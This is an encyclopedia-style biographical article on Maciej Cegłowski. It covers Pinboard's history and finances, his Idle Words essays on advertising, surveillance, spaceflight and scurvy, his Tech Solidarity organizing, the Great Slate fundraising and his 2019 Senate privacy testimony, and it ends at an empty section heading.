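# Maciej Cegłowski: Pinboard founder, Idle Words essayist and technology critic

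## Programmer and owner of Pinboard and Delicious, 1997 to 2026

Maciej Cegłowski is a Polish-born American programmer and writer who runs Pinboard, a paid website where people save and archive their bookmarks, almost entirely by himself. He also publishes essays and the text of his conference talks on his personal site, Idle Words. People who follow arguments about artificial intelligence mostly know him from one of those talks, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). His CV describes it as a critique of "hard takeoff" scenarios, in which an AI system improves itself so fast that people have no time to respond. By 2016 he had been living off his small web business for seven years, and had spent those years mocking large web companies.

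Cegłowski was born in Warsaw in 1975 and has lived in the United States since he was six. He graduated from Middlebury College in 1997 with a double major in Russian and studio art. His early programming work included open-source search tools for universities, some of them written in the programming language Perl. Among these were an engine that matched documents by statistical patterns in their vocabulary and a program that labeled English words by part of speech. His later freelance jobs included a music recommendation engine for France Telecom and a service that played podcasts over an ordinary phone line. He then became the first engineer at Yahoo's internal startup incubator, where he worked on Pipes, a visual tool for programming with web data, and built FareMaps, a visual search tool for air fares that his CV lists as "last seen entering Yahoo Legal". He also rebuilt the ad-serving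 system at the blogging company Six Apart and designed an internal data warehouse for Twitter. He later criticized some of this technology in his talks.

### A fee that rose with every signup

Pinboard began as a deliberate copy of Delicious, a free site founded in 2003 that had made social bookmarking popular. Delicious users saved links on the site instead of in their own browsers, tagged them, and could browse what others had saved. Yahoo bought Delicious and, in Cegłowski's opinion, ruined it. In a January 2010 post quoted in Pixel Envy's *Pinboard Acquires Delicious* (2017), he wrote that Yahoo's management had "single-handedly created our market" through its product decisions.

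His second motive was that his own old links kept breaking. In *Remembrance of Links Past* (2011) he tested 300 saved addresses for each year from 1997 to 2011 and found that about a quarter stop working every seven years. That is probably an undercount, since his script could not detect dead pages that redirect elsewhere or domains that now hold only advertisements. Pinboard's more expensive account therefore stores a copy of every page the user bookmarks.

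Pinboard went live on July 9, 2009, from a kitchen in Botoșani, Romania. Cegłowski's CV calls it a one-man business, which it was for most of its life, but it began with two founders. In a tenth-anniversary post, *I can't stop winning!* (2019), he thanked his co-founder, Peter Gadjokov, who thought of the name, and Joshua Schachter, the founder of Delicious, who gave his blessing to the copy and contributed ideas for the pricing.

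New Pinboard users paid a one-time fee, which rose by a fraction of a cent with each signup. It was a little under $3 in the first week, $9.15 when TechRadar reviewed the site at a time when the future of Delicious was in doubt, and $10.55 by December 2014. The fee helped pay for development because Pinboard carried no advertising, which Cegłowski came to regard as the root of the web's surveillance problem. It was also meant to slow growth and keep out spammers. In a February 2021 email to early users, Cegłowski called it "more of an anti-spam measure than a revenue model".

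From January 2015, new users paid $11 a year for a basic account, while the archiving account stayed at $25. Cegłowski wrote in *New Pricing Policy* (2014) that he made the change mainly because he was tired of explaining the old system, since many customers already believed they were paying annually. People who had joined earlier kept what they had bought, which became expensive for him. By February 2021, when a new basic account cost $22 a year, someone who had paid $9.15 at the end of 2010 had paid about 90 cents per year of use. By Cegłowski's count in the 2021 email, people who had paid once, in 2009 or 2010, made up about two thirds of all basic users.

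The business was still a good one. In *Pinboard Turns Seven* (2016), Cegłowski added revenue to the table of statistics he posts on the site's anniversary, because he was "no longer afraid of competitors". The site made $234,000 in revenue that year from about 24,000 active users, or just under $10 each. Running it cost around $17,000, which left about $217,000 before taxes. Revenue had been $160,000 the year before, but the 2016 figure is a little inflated because the first subscription renewals had come due and some customers paid for several years at once.

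### The Delicious exodus

On December 16, 2010, a slide leaked from an internal Yahoo meeting showed the Delicious logo in a group marked "sunset". Yahoo soon said it meant to sell the site, not close it, but users were already leaving. Pinboard had gained about six thousand users from Delicious over the previous eighteen months, a pace that suited Cegłowski. After the leak, eleven thousand more joined. They uploaded ten million bookmarks in the first week, and forty-odd of them asked for refunds.

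*Anatomy of a Crushing* (2011), Cegłowski's account of those days, also defends plain technology. He had just been consulting on Rails, a popular framework for building websites, and he thought its users added clever layers they did not need. Pinboard was little more than a set of tuned database queries on rented servers with far more memory than the site required. With traffic at about twenty times its usual level, the median page still loaded in under a third of a second. He also credits luck. Three months earlier, a CNN link to his Bedbug Registry, a public forum for people with infestations, had overwhelmed the web server it shared with Pinboard and forced a repair.

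Saving new bookmarks went much worse than displaying old ones. Cegłowski had set up the table that stored tags with a fixed-length field of 255 characters, without considering load. The database reserved three bytes per character, so even a five-letter tag took up 765 bytes. The table grew to 80 gigabytes, and updating it took three quarters of the time needed to save a bookmark. At the worst point, new customers waited about ten hours for their collections to appear.

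Cegłowski also concluded that a free site would have had to close signups or look for investors, whereas he could hire contractors and add hardware at once. A rough calculation supports him. At six dollars an account, the price he mentions from before the rush, eleven thousand signups would have brought in $66,000, not counting archiving upgrades. His December bill for extra rented computers was a little over $600. But the same episode makes Pinboard a hard example to follow. In October 2011 Cegłowski reported that seven days had brought in half of all the revenue the site had ever earned.

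A second wave came in September 2011, when the founders of YouTube, who had bought Delicious through their company AVOS, relaunched it without the networks, tag bundles, subscriptions and feeds that its heaviest users relied on. Many of those users were readers and writers of fan fiction, who had built an elaborate search system out of tags for characters, moods, length and explicitness. Baker-Whitelaw recounts in *Pinboard just bought Delicious, which brings a wild story full circle* that the new Delicious could not even search for the "/" sign, which fans use to mark romantic pairings.

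Cegłowski knew of these fans through Britta Gustafson, a former community manager at Delicious. He asked them in a tweet what they wanted from Pinboard. About two days later, they had written a specification of about 50 pages, with code samples and a table of contents, and he took it seriously. The site later offered a front page that separated popular fan links from popular technology links, and in August 2012 he added tag bundles. He reassured his older customers, whom he called "quiet link hoarders", that he would not rebuild the site around the newcomers. In a later talk published on Idle Words, *Fan is A Tool-Using Animal*, he said that he used to mock fandom and was speaking "by way of atonement".

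### Thirty-seven dollars and a fellowship

By 2012 Cegłowski had a profitable company with no investors, in an industry where companies normally started by raising investment. In December he announced a startup fund, the Pinboard Investment Co-Prosperity Cloud. Each successful applicant would receive $37, enough for six months of web hosting and a hot drink, according to the announcement excerpted in *The Pinboard Investment Co-Prosperity Cloud* (2012).

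He expected few applications and received 306. *Pinboard Co-Prosperity Winners* (2013) names the six projects he funded, for $222 in total. They were a site for food gardeners, weather forecasts that sailors could receive by email, pre-secured machine images for cloud servers, a log for board-game players, a market for home baking and a booking system for school interviews. Most were small, useful but dull, and aimed at a market with one bad or overpriced incumbent. He noted that the board-game project was in almost exactly the situation that had led him to build Pinboard.

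He explained the argument behind the joke to the journalist Michelle Goodman (2013) in *The $37 Investor*. He argued that if a founder can write the software without pay, most ideas need no further funding. Founders do need a first group of customers, so he offered publicity and introductions, and he turned away anyone who already had funding or startup experience. He wanted to remove the stigma from what the industry calls lifestyle businesses, which give their owners a living and independence but never become huge. A weakness of the argument is that programmers who work without pay for months on an unproven site are investing the wages they could have earned elsewhere. A well-known blogger's attention is also harder to get than $37, and the contest could not separate its effect from the effect of doing without capital.

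In 2016 Cegłowski entered Pinboard in a competition for places in the fellowship program of Y Combinator, the best-known investor in very young startups and a frequent target of his criticism. The competition took place on Hacker News, Y Combinator's discussion site. His entry, titled "Make Y Combinator Great Again", offered the investors a stake in "the Bay Area's slowest-growing unicorn", a unicorn being a startup worth a billion dollars. It received the most votes, but Y Combinator did not choose it. Cegłowski makes the same joke in his yearly statistics, which include a row labeled "funding" beneath the revenue figures, with zero for every entry.

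That spring he also refused to do unpaid work for IFTTT, a funded company whose service links websites so that an event on one triggers an action on another. IFTTT wanted the sites it connected to write and maintain the connecting code themselves. In *My Heroic and Lazy Stand Against IFTTT* (2016), he objected to the labor and to the contract, which barred him from competing with IFTTT and gave the company rights to patent claims on his improvements. IFTTT had told its users that it would drop Pinboard on April 4, but the day before, Cegłowski reported that IFTTT would keep the connection running at least through the end of the year.

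### Buying Delicious

Delicious continued to change owners, and in May 2017 its latest owners sold it to Cegłowski for $35,000, a price he confirmed to The Next Web in *It's the end of an era, as Pinboard buys and shutters del.icio.us* (2017). His CV gives 2004 and $21 million for Yahoo's earlier purchase of Delicious, but his announcement, *Pinboard Acquires Delicious* (2017), gives 2005 and $15 million to $30 million. Press reports from the time date Yahoo's purchase to December 2005.

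In the announcement he told Delicious users that the site would stay online but that they could not save new bookmarks after June 15. They could move to Pinboard for $11 a year, or export their collections once he had repaired the export link, which had been switched off some months earlier. He said there was no rush. Delicious held over a billion bookmarks, and he said he had bought it partly to keep it from disappearing from the web.

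The Next Web thought buying Delicious was shrewd if enough of its users switched to Pinboard. At $11 each, about 3,200 of them would have covered the purchase price within a year, but how many switched is unknown. By July 2020 Delicious was offline. Cegłowski wrote in *Pinboard is Eleven* (2020) that he was looking for a way to bring it back without the automated spam still aimed at it, and later that month he reported progress in reading its database. The site remains inactive in 2026. Cegłowski kept the data from another careless buyer, but people who believed him when he said there was no time pressure lost access to their bookmarks.

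### Fewer users and older code

In 2014, in *Pinboard Turns Five*, Cegłowski compared himself to a small-town banker on the prairie in the 1880s, whose job was to project calm and permanence. He named burnout as the largest risk to the site. He was its only employee, so when he was out of reach for five weeks in early 2016, he had to ask a friend, Nat Torkington, to mind the servers.

The strain began to show in November 2016, when he started traveling to organize technology workers. In *Eight Years of Victory* (2017), he admitted that he sometimes ignored support emails for weeks and had a backlog of "very, very, very irate messages". Two years later he wrote that customers had grown irate while he spent 2017 on organizing and 2018 on political fundraising, and that he was trying to win them back. The figures below come from his anniversary posts, except for the last row, which comes from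 his CV. The CV is undated, but it mentions seventeen years of solo work, which places it in 2026.

| Year | Active users | Archived pages (terabytes) | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 16,000 | 3.0 | $178,000 |
| 2014 | 24,000 | 14.2 | $193,000 |
| 2017 | 29,000 | 31.8 | $259,000 |
| 2019 | 21,000 | 57 | $222,000 |
| 2020 | 19,000 | 82 | $212,000 |
| 2026 | 12,000 | over 60 | not given |

Active users have fallen by almost 60 percent from the 2017 peak, if he has counted them the same way throughout. Neglect and price are both likely causes, since the basic fee doubled between 2017 and 2021. The archive figure of "over 60 terabytes" is lower than the 82 he reported in 2020, perhaps because he deleted or compressed old copies or quoted a cautious number. He also says in the CV that Pinboard has made a profit every year since launch, which fits the revenue and running costs he has published.

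He has mostly agreed with the complaints. During the pandemic he moved the site onto current versions of its software, having been unable for years to run a copy of it on a modern laptop. In the 2021 email he compared his job to running a restaurant alone in an old château, where the soup sometimes arrives cold because the cook is chasing bats, and conceded that the diners "rightfully complain". He asked early users to start paying annually so that he could hire a former intern and finish long-promised work, including a new programming interface for outside software. He still describes the business as a one-man operation in his CV, so if he did hire help, the arrangement has ended.

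In *A Cavalcade of Updates* (2025), Cegłowski described months of automated traffic, mostly from China, that imitated ordinary visitors from tens of thousands of addresses. He had to hide some public pages behind a login, which angered people who used Pinboard to share links, and then reopened them behind a test meant to screen out bots. Software now does some of the work he once hoped to hire people for. His CV lists AI-assisted testing, "code gardening" and development of new features.

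## Essays and conference talks at Idle Words, 2002 to 2026

Idle Words, whose motto is "brevity is for the weak", is seven years older than Pinboard. Its archive begins in May 2002, and Cegłowski posted in every month of 2003 but in only one month of 2011. Much of his later writing for the site consisted of conference talks that he published as text. His list of "greatest hits" includes a celebration of Argentine steak, an attempt to learn the tango, and the history of an imaginary tunnel that carries burritos from California to New Jersey.

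The most quarrelsome piece on that list is *Dabblers And Blowhards* (2005), an attack on Paul Graham, a programmer who had made a fortune in the dot-com boom and co-founded Y Combinator that year. Graham had argued that programmers and painters are unusually alike because both make things. Cegłowski, who had painted in oils full-time for a few years, replied that pastry chefs make things too. He argued that a program has to run and do a job, while the only objective demand on a painter is that the paint stay on the canvas. He also accused Graham of getting the art history wrong. Graham had written that oil paint let fifteenth-century painters blend and repaint as they went. According to Cegłowski, those painters applied thin glazes over a precise underdrawing and did not use the looser method, called alla prima.

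Graham appears to have replied four years later, in the Hacker News thread *Paul Graham On Two Kinds of Programmers and Painters* (2009). The commenter said practically everything in the essay was mistaken and pointed to Frans Hals, who painted alla prima in the early 1600s. Hals is a fair counterexample to Cegłowski's suggestion that this was a twentieth-century technique, but he doesn't bear on Cegłowski's point about the fifteenth century.

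In August 2005, with one Space Shuttle in orbit and the rest of the fleet grounded, Cegłowski published *A Rocket To Nowhere*, which asked what the Shuttle was for. NASA had expected to fly it as often as every two weeks and needed cargo, so it asked the Air Force to give up its own rockets. The Air Force agreed, on condition that the Shuttle could carry heavy spy satellites over the poles and land after a single orbit. The Earth would have turned in the meantime, so the Shuttle had to glide more than a thousand miles sideways to reach its base. That required bigger wings, and their weight called for a stronger rocket and a more complicated heat shield. The Shuttle never flew a polar mission. In his telling, NASA then justified the Shuttle by building a space station for it to visit, and justified the station by having a Shuttle to supply it. He thought the science on board was mostly a pretext,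 because NASA had to automate the experiments to carry enough of them to look worthwhile, and automated experiments do not need a crew.

The blogger Anil Dash agreed with Cegłowski in *A Big Truck With Wings* (2005). Dash had adored the Shuttle as a child but slowly realized that it could not do what he wanted from space exploration. Cegłowski's forecast was less accurate than his history of the Shuttle. He assumed a failure rate of about 2 percent and put the chance of losing another orbiter in the 28 remaining flights at "about 50-50". At that rate the chance was 43 percent, and the Shuttle flew 21 more missions without a loss before it retired in 2011.

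*Scott and Scurvy* (2010) describes how people lost a known cure for scurvy. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice to its sailors at the end of the eighteenth century. Its hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy cases in 1780 and two from 1806 to 1810. Yet in 1911 Robert Falcon Scott set out for the South Pole on rations that contained no vitamin C, and his advisers blamed scurvy on tainted meat.

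Cegłowski traces the loss of the cure for scurvy through a series of fairly reasonable steps. In 1860 the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to limes from British colonies. Many people believed that acid was the active ingredient, and limes are more acidic, but fresh lime juice is only a quarter as effective as lemon juice. The navy's juice was far from fresh, and open tanks and copper pipes had destroyed much of its remaining effect. Nobody noticed for years because steamships had made most voyages too short for scurvy to develop. Then, on polar expeditions, men who drank their lime juice every day fell ill while men who ate fresh bear meat stayed healthy. Doctors had just seen bacteria explain typhus and cholera, so they looked for bacteria here too, which helped to discredit a working cure. Cegłowski credits the cure's recovery to "blind luck". A reader who went back to the primary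 sources wrote a sequel, *Solving Scurvy Through Deus Ex Machina*, which gives the story a more optimistic second half.

In *Web Design* (2014), a talk to designers in Washington, Cegłowski argued that computers were becoming good enough, as airliners had decades earlier. In the 1960s, he recalled, Boeing's best engineers worked on a supersonic airliner while its second team designed the 747 as a stopgap. The supersonic plane never entered service, and Boeing's newest airliner flew slower than the 707 of the 1950s, because crossing an ocean in six hours turned out to be fast enough. He thought computers were reaching the same point, since heat had stopped processor speeds from climbing in about 2005, and he predicted that the internet of 2060 would look recognizably like that of 2014. He considered this good news for designers, who could improve what they had instead of chasing the next big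 thing. He also mocked the fear of superintelligent machines, the subject of his best-known talk two years later.

### How advertising led to tracking

He developed his case against the advertising business in *The Internet With a Human Face*, the closing talk at a design conference in Düsseldorf in May 2014. He compared the internet to the car, which changed society in ways our great-grandparents could not have expected (summarized in Wallbank, 2014, *Building an internet we're not ashamed of*). He told his German audience that Americans had about zero concern for Germans' privacy, and he invited them to replace one or two of the giant American sites (quoted in Boing Boing, 2014, *The Internet With a Human Face*).

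In the economic part of the talk, Cegłowski discussed sites that don't earn enough from ads to cover their costs and rely on money from investors who expect the ads to pay off later. He called this arrangement "investor storytime", which the journalist Mathew Ingram explains as a fairy tale that companies tell their backers about advertising revenue.

The programmer Marco Arment (2014) linked to *The Internet With A Human Face* and told his readers to make time for it. The best-known response came from Ethan Zuckerman, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Internet's Original Sin*, published in The Atlantic in August 2014, Zuckerman apologized for writing the code for an early pop-up ad in the 1990s and used Cegłowski's talk to explain how the web had gone wrong. He added that hardly any startup can plausibly promise investors that it will grow as large as Facebook, so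 it has to promise that each of its ads will be worth more than Facebook's, which requires knowing more about each person who sees one. Zuckerman suggested charging users instead, and gave Pinboard as an example.

*What Happens Next Will Amaze You* (2015), a talk Cegłowski gave in Copenhagen, contains the fullest version of the argument. He thanked Zuckerman, among others, for help with it. He describes advertising before the web as fairly harmless. Advertisers paid to fill blank rectangles that publishers left for them, and could not tell which half of their spending was wasted. On the web, they could count views and clicks, and connect the clicks to sales. Networks such as Google's AdSense began filling the rectangles automatically. Companies then pooled their records to follow one person across many sites, guess when she was about to marry or have a baby, and charge her whatever she could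 afford. By his account, all this raised revenue by 15 to 30 percent.

It also attracted thieves. Their bots loaded pages and clicked on the ads, crudely at first, then using real browsers and realistic mouse movements. Eventually the bots ran on hacked home computers, where the owner's browsing history made them look human. Ad networks responded with scripts that inspect every visitor's browser more closely to check that a person is there. Tracking had made ads valuable enough to attract fraud, and the fraud led to more tracking. Cegłowski sums up the fraud as "fake websites serving real ads to fake traffic for real money". Boing Boing's *Botwars vs ad-tech* (2015) called the talk another of his "barn-burning speeches".

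He concludes that fraud wipes out everything advertisers gained from surveillance, but his numbers do not quite support this. He cites estimates that fraud takes between 10 and 50 percent of an advertising budget. If wasted budget reduces sales in proportion, a 15 percent gain disappears once fraud passes about 13 percent, and a 30 percent gain once it passes about 23 percent, so tracking still produces a net gain at the low end of his range. Individual losses can be much higher than the estimates. Freethought Blogs' *Does online advertising work?* (2022) describes an online audio shop whose owner learned that fraudulent clicks were taking 90 percent of the budget for automated ads. Cegłowski also said there was "absolutely an advertising bubble", which has not burst in the eleven years since, and that desperate companies would sell their data to anyone when it did.

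Advertising scripts also make pages heavy. In *The Website Obesity Crisis*, a 2015 talk in Sydney, he complained that sites made mostly of text were growing every year, and he proposed that none of them should be larger than the major works of Russian literature. One of his examples, quoted in Ignore the Code's *Web Bloat* (2016), was a 900-kilobyte page showing a single tweet, which was almost 100 kilobytes larger than Bulgakov's novel *The Master and Margarita*. More recently, Willison (2026), in *PCGamer Article Performance Audit*, found that an article with 10 to 15 kilobytes of text downloaded 5.5 megabytes within a minute, and traced over 82 percent of the traffic to advertising and tracking.

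### Records as radioactive waste

Services could track people without keeping the results forever. Cegłowski blames the habit of keeping everything partly on programmers, who have all lost data at some point and now refuse to throw any away. According to Nielsen's (2021) notes on *The Internet With a Human Face*, Cegłowski said in 2014 that as a boy he was told his misdeeds would go on his "permanent record", later found out there was no such thing, and then watched his own generation build one. Most of that record is behavioral data, such as location, searches and clicks, which a service can observe without people deliberately sharing it.

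In *Haunted By Data*, a talk given in New York in October 2015, Cegłowski told a conference of data engineers to think of personal data as radioactive waste. Nuclear waste stays dangerous for much longer than any institution guarding it will last. Similarly, personal data can hurt people for as long as they live, and sometimes their children, while the companies that hold it change hands or close within years. He adds that nuclear waste includes a small amount of spent fuel, which everyone handles carefully, and a much larger amount of mildly contaminated clothing and soil. People take similar care with medical and financial records but not with fitness logs or search queries, although a fitness log can reveal a lunchtime affair and people accidentally paste passwords into search boxes.

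The danger of keeping a record can grow as the world around it changes. Cegłowski noted that having Communist friends was fashionable in Hollywood in the early 1940s, when the Soviet Union was an American ally, but could end a career ten years later. He also imagined a gay man in Moscow who starts a private diary on the blogging site LiveJournal in 2004. A Russian company buys the site in 2007, and a few years later the state adopts homophobia as an ideology. Eric Schmidt of Google had advised people not to do things they would not want made public, but neither the diarist nor people in 1940s Hollywood could have known what to avoid. Cegłowski suggested that engineers who still trusted their own government picture Richard Nixon in their data center, logged in with full access.

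The comparison with plutonium is weaker on disposal, because companies can delete data. Cegłowski's advice was to collect less, store less and keep nothing forever, and he wanted a legal limit of 90 days on behavioral data. But data, unlike plutonium, can be copied, so deletion does little good once a company has sold the data or thieves have taken it. Deleting data properly is also harder than it sounds. Cegłowski admitted in Copenhagen that his own service only flagged closed accounts as deleted and kept their contents.

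He warned the engineers that one well-publicized disaster could turn the public against their whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident had done to nuclear power. He exaggerated when he said the United States had not broken ground on a nuclear plant since 1973. Construction of new reactors had started at existing plants in Georgia and South Carolina in 2013.

### Who pays if advertising does not

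Many people on the web, unlike Pinboard's customers, cannot afford a subscription. *Why I Work on Ads*, a defense of the advertising business by someone who works in it, makes this its central point. Even if paying for each site were effortless, some people would have much less to spend than others, and ads let them use the sites anyway. A Jagiellonian University project on data law observes that someone who cannot afford a dentist can still use Gmail and Google Maps. Breanna (2023), who found other transgender people through the early internet, argues in *What the well-meaning critics of online advertising are missing* that small publishers serving diverse communities get a considerable part of their income from targeted ads.

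In the Copenhagen talk, Cegłowski had proposed keeping the ads and banning third-party tracking. A site could still let an outside network fill its ad space, but the network could choose ads only by the content of the page and what the site itself knew about the visitor, and could not keep any data of its own. He said this would merely restore the situation of 2004. Free sites would stay free, so readers without money would not lose access. The effect on Breanna's publishers is less clear. Cegłowski expected niche sites to benefit, since fraud lowers the price of all advertising, but he gave no figures for what they would earn from ads targeted with less data about their readers.

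By 2017, when he gave the talk *Notes from an Emergency*, Cegłowski was more worried about politics. He opened with the rise of ethnic nationalists who skillfully used internet tools that programmers had meant for promoting democracy.

### Against sending people to Mars

Cegłowski returned to writing about space with *Why Not Mars* (2023). His main technical objection to a crewed mission is life support. Earth and Mars line up for an efficient trip only about every 26 months, so a crew that lands and waits for the next chance to leave is away for close to three years. He examined this constraint further in *The Shape of a Mars Mission* (2025). For most of the mission, nobody can send spare parts or bring the crew home early. The machines that recycle air and water on the International Space Station break down regularly and depend on replacements from Earth. Engineers would have to spend heavily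 to build versions that run for years without replacements, and those versions would have few other uses. Astronauts would also bring microbes, which could ruin the search for life on Mars.

Cegłowski estimated that a first human landing on Mars would cost more than half a trillion dollars and did not expect one before 2050. Robots already explore the planet for far less. He called the landing program a "faith-based initiative" because he found that no such argument persuaded its supporters.

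*The Lunacy of Artemis* (2024) is close to a sequel to the Shuttle essay. Artemis is NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon, officially as preparation for Mars, and Cegłowski argues that NASA again started with the hardware and worked out the mission around it. He says the program was built around an expensive rocket derived from Shuttle parts and a capsule that cannot get into and out of a low lunar orbit. Planners therefore chose a distant orbit and a lander that has to refuel repeatedly in space before heading to the Moon.

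Supporters of crewed flight answer that people are much better explorers than robots. Steve Squyres, the lead scientist for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, wrote in *Roving Mars* (2005) that a person could do in under a minute most of what a rover does in a perfect day. Cegłowski replies that rules against contamination and risk would keep astronauts away from the most interesting places, so they would have to rely on robots anyway. Rovers are also much cheaper. Perseverance cost about $2.7 billion, so half a trillion dollars would pay for roughly 185 rovers like it. Congress might never offer that sum for rovers, though. Cegłowski reported in 2005 that NASA's defenders believed crewed flight kept money flowing to the agency's less glamorous work.

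In 2026 Cegłowski announced a newsletter, *Mars for the Rest of Us*, which costs $5 a month and draws on five years of notes. Its early subjects include radiation, gaps in life-support technology, and what weightlessness does to eyes and bones. He is clearly fond of the planet, and calls the case that it once harbored life "very strong". His next post on Idle Words, *Artemis II Is Not Safe to Fly*, was about the first Artemis mission with a crew.

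## Tech Solidarity, campaign security and the Senate testimony, 2016 to 2020

Cegłowski founded Tech Solidarity in November 2016, after Donald Trump won the presidency. He had warned for years that a hostile government could take over the personal data held by the technology industry, and he did not trust the industry's executives to resist. The group first met in San Francisco on November 28 and soon spread to Boston, New York, Chicago, Seattle, Portland and Washington, according to the P2P Foundation's *With tech leaders swiftly capitulating to Trump*.

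After the first meeting, Leigh Honeywell and Ka-Ping Yee drafted the Never Again pledge. Signers promised to quit their jobs rather than help build a registry of Muslims, and to work on destroying dangerous collections of data. Nearly 3,000 technology workers signed within days. Cegłowski (2016) told the first New York meeting that companies that had refused to comment on a registry then rushed to say they would never build one. He admitted that this promise required little of them, since Facebook already held enough data to identify its Muslim users. He valued the pledge because employees had acted together and against their management's wishes.

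Cegłowski (2017) told a Bay Area meeting in January why he was relying on employees. He said that users could not boycott monopolies whose real customers were advertisers, that founders had arranged to keep control of their companies regardless of what shareholders wanted, and that news organizations depended on the big platforms for readers. Engineers, however, were hard to hire and took months to train. He asked them to meet in person, press their employers to store less data, learn labor law and eventually form unions at Facebook and Google. "We want people to be afraid of the political power of their employees," he told Quartz, as quoted by the ACLU.

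Labor law offered strikers less certain protection than Cegłowski suggested. He told the January meeting that companies could not fire foreign workers on H-1B visas for going on strike. Michelle Miller of coworker.org, a site for workplace campaigns, told the same meeting that the law protects any two employees who act together to advance their workplace interests. It might not protect a strike against a government registry, which would be mainly about other people's interests. Tech Solidarity never produced the unions he wanted, and the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tech Solidarity* (2021) lists it as "a failed attempt" to organize technology workers.

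### The Great Slate

In late 2017 Cegłowski began raising money for a "Great Slate" of Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives. He gave two reasons in *The Great Slate* (2018), an essay he published on Idle Words a week before the midterm election. A Democratic House could investigate any attempt to rig the 2020 census, which would determine how many seats each state held for a decade. A decisive win would also show ambitious politicians that open white nationalism loses elections.

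He asked technology workers in safely Democratic cities to give directly to candidates in Republican-leaning districts that big Democratic donors ignored. He looked for large, fairly poor districts where a woman was running against a much better-funded Republican, and preferred candidates who would spend the money on local organizing instead of Washington consultants. Donors gave nearly $5 million in all. They gave $1.18 million of it in the third quarter of 2018, according to the fundraising page quoted in *The Great Slate* (Gruber, 2018).

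Thirteen of the candidates reached the November ballot. Democrats won the House, but the slate "got stomped", as Cegłowski told donors four days later in *The Great Slate Post Mortem* (2018). Eleven candidates lost by wide margins and one lost narrowly. The other, Jared Golden of Maine, won after the state counted the second choices of people who had voted for independents. Democrats also won two districts where the slate had backed someone else in the primary.

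J.D. Scholten, the candidate who lost narrowly, ran in Iowa in 2018 against Steve King, a congressman Cegłowski called a Nazi sympathizer. Scholten lost by about 3 points in a district where the previous Democrat had lost by almost 23. Tech Solidarity's *The Great Slate 2020* (2020) credits this result with preparing the way for King's defeat in the 2020 Republican primary. Scholten then lost to King's replacement by about 24 points, so the 2018 race was probably close largely because of King.

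Cegłowski believed that organizers could bring out people who rarely vote, and Jess King's campaign in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, was a test of this. The campaign called every household several times and, by his estimate, knocked on more than 100,000 doors in the final week. King lost by 59 to 41 percent, the margin forecasters expected for such a district. Cegłowski concluded that the organizing had achieved nothing at the polls, although she might have done worse without it.

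The fundraising page had said that every candidate had "a clear path to victory". Cegłowski was franker with donors after the defeat, writing in the post-mortem that he had known since February, when new boundaries made the district much more Republican, that a win in Lancaster was almost impossible. He raised money again in 2020 for Golden and Scholten, and Tech Solidarity's *The State Slate* added eleven state legislative races. Between the two elections he reported from the Hong Kong protests in *A Walk in Hong Kong* (2019), and he wrote about protest again in *Protests and Power* (2020).

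### Teaching campaigns to protect their email

While raising money, Cegłowski also traveled the country teaching computer security. According to his CV, he trained about 40 campaigns and a couple of dozen journalists. He wanted to prevent a repeat of the 2016 attack in which Russian hackers lured John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, to a fake login page and stole his emails. Volunteers used the same training materials. The Outline describes one who told a campaign to stop reusing passwords and to add a second login step that did not depend only on a phone.

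Cegłowski was gloomy about the results. "The situation is a complete disaster," he said in Mother Jones' *Campaigns Are at Serious Risk of Being Hacked* (2018). He called his effort "quixotic" in a Washington Post article that fall, according to Mother Jones' *After Training Dozens of Democratic Campaigns on Email Security*. Writing on Idle Words (2019), he compared emailing security guides to campaigns with "sending microbiology textbooks to a plague ship", because accurate guides could still be useless without someone there to help. He also thought campaigns should not be left in charge of their own defense, since they had small budgets and their attackers were professionals employed by governments.

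### The Senate hearing

On May 7, 2019, Cegłowski testified before the Senate Banking Committee, which was studying the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, as a possible model for the United States. The other witnesses were Peter Chase, a former diplomat who worked at the German Marshall Fund, and Jay Cline, who advised banks and insurers on privacy at the accounting firm PwC. Cegłowski told the senators that his necktie was better regulated than his entire industry because it had a label on the back. In 2017 he had mocked technology executives for wearing "neckties of fear" to meet Trump.

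His written statement, *Privacy Rights and Data Collection in a Digital Economy* (2019), separates two meanings of privacy. Laws usually deal with data privacy, which means keeping sensitive records, such as medical files, from people who have no right to see them. Cegłowski granted that the big technology companies worked hard at this. He was more concerned with an older meaning, a part of life in which people can be sure that nobody is permanently recording what they do. It covers workplaces, churches and clubs as well as homes. He called the companies the "gravediggers" of this kind of privacy, which a company can destroy just by making records, even if it guards them perfectly.

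Much of what they record is behavioral data, down to how fast a person scrolls or whether a person starts a comment and deletes it. Older laws protected things people meant to communicate, such as letters and phone calls. Few people would think of a pause over a photo as information about them.

Cegłowski thought the GDPR relied too heavily on asking people's permission. When he opened a weather site from a European address, it asked him to accept 119 services and trackers. Visitors had to wait another two minutes for the forecast, whatever they chose. He spent an hour reading the policies of the blogging site Tumblr, which listed 201 advertising partners, and still could not tell what they were tracking. He argued that if an expert could not understand the request, nobody was giving informed consent.

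People also could not easily refuse. Some landlords and employers had begun asking to see applicants' Facebook accounts, and schools used Facebook to reach parents. Some European sites put a Google bot test on the consent form, so visitors who blocked Google could not submit it.

Another objection, which he credited to the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, would apply even if everyone could refuse. He compared personal data to a jigsaw puzzle, in which someone with all the pieces but one can work out the shape of the missing piece and often the picture on it. A company with records on millions of people can learn which purchases tend to go with an anxiety disorder, then guess that a particular customer has one although she never told anyone. Medical privacy law may not cover that guess, even though it protects her diagnosis.

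Cegłowski cited a 2017 study in which a program looked for signs of depression in people's Instagram photos and, he wrote, outperformed doctors. The researchers had compared the program with general practitioners' average success rate in earlier work, not with doctors who examined the same people. Chase objected at the hearing that such inferences are often less accurate than technologists claim. That weakens the claim that companies can discover anyone's secrets, but someone can still lose a job or a loan because of a wrong guess.

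The Instagram example also weakens an answer Cegłowski gave later. When Senator Doug Jones asked whether consent mattered if companies could work from public information, Cegłowski replied that the power of inference comes from behavioral data, which only the largest companies can collect and store. But people had posted the Instagram photos deliberately, and his written statement warns about inferences from public data. Limits on behavioral data would not prevent those inferences.

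### Money laundering for bias

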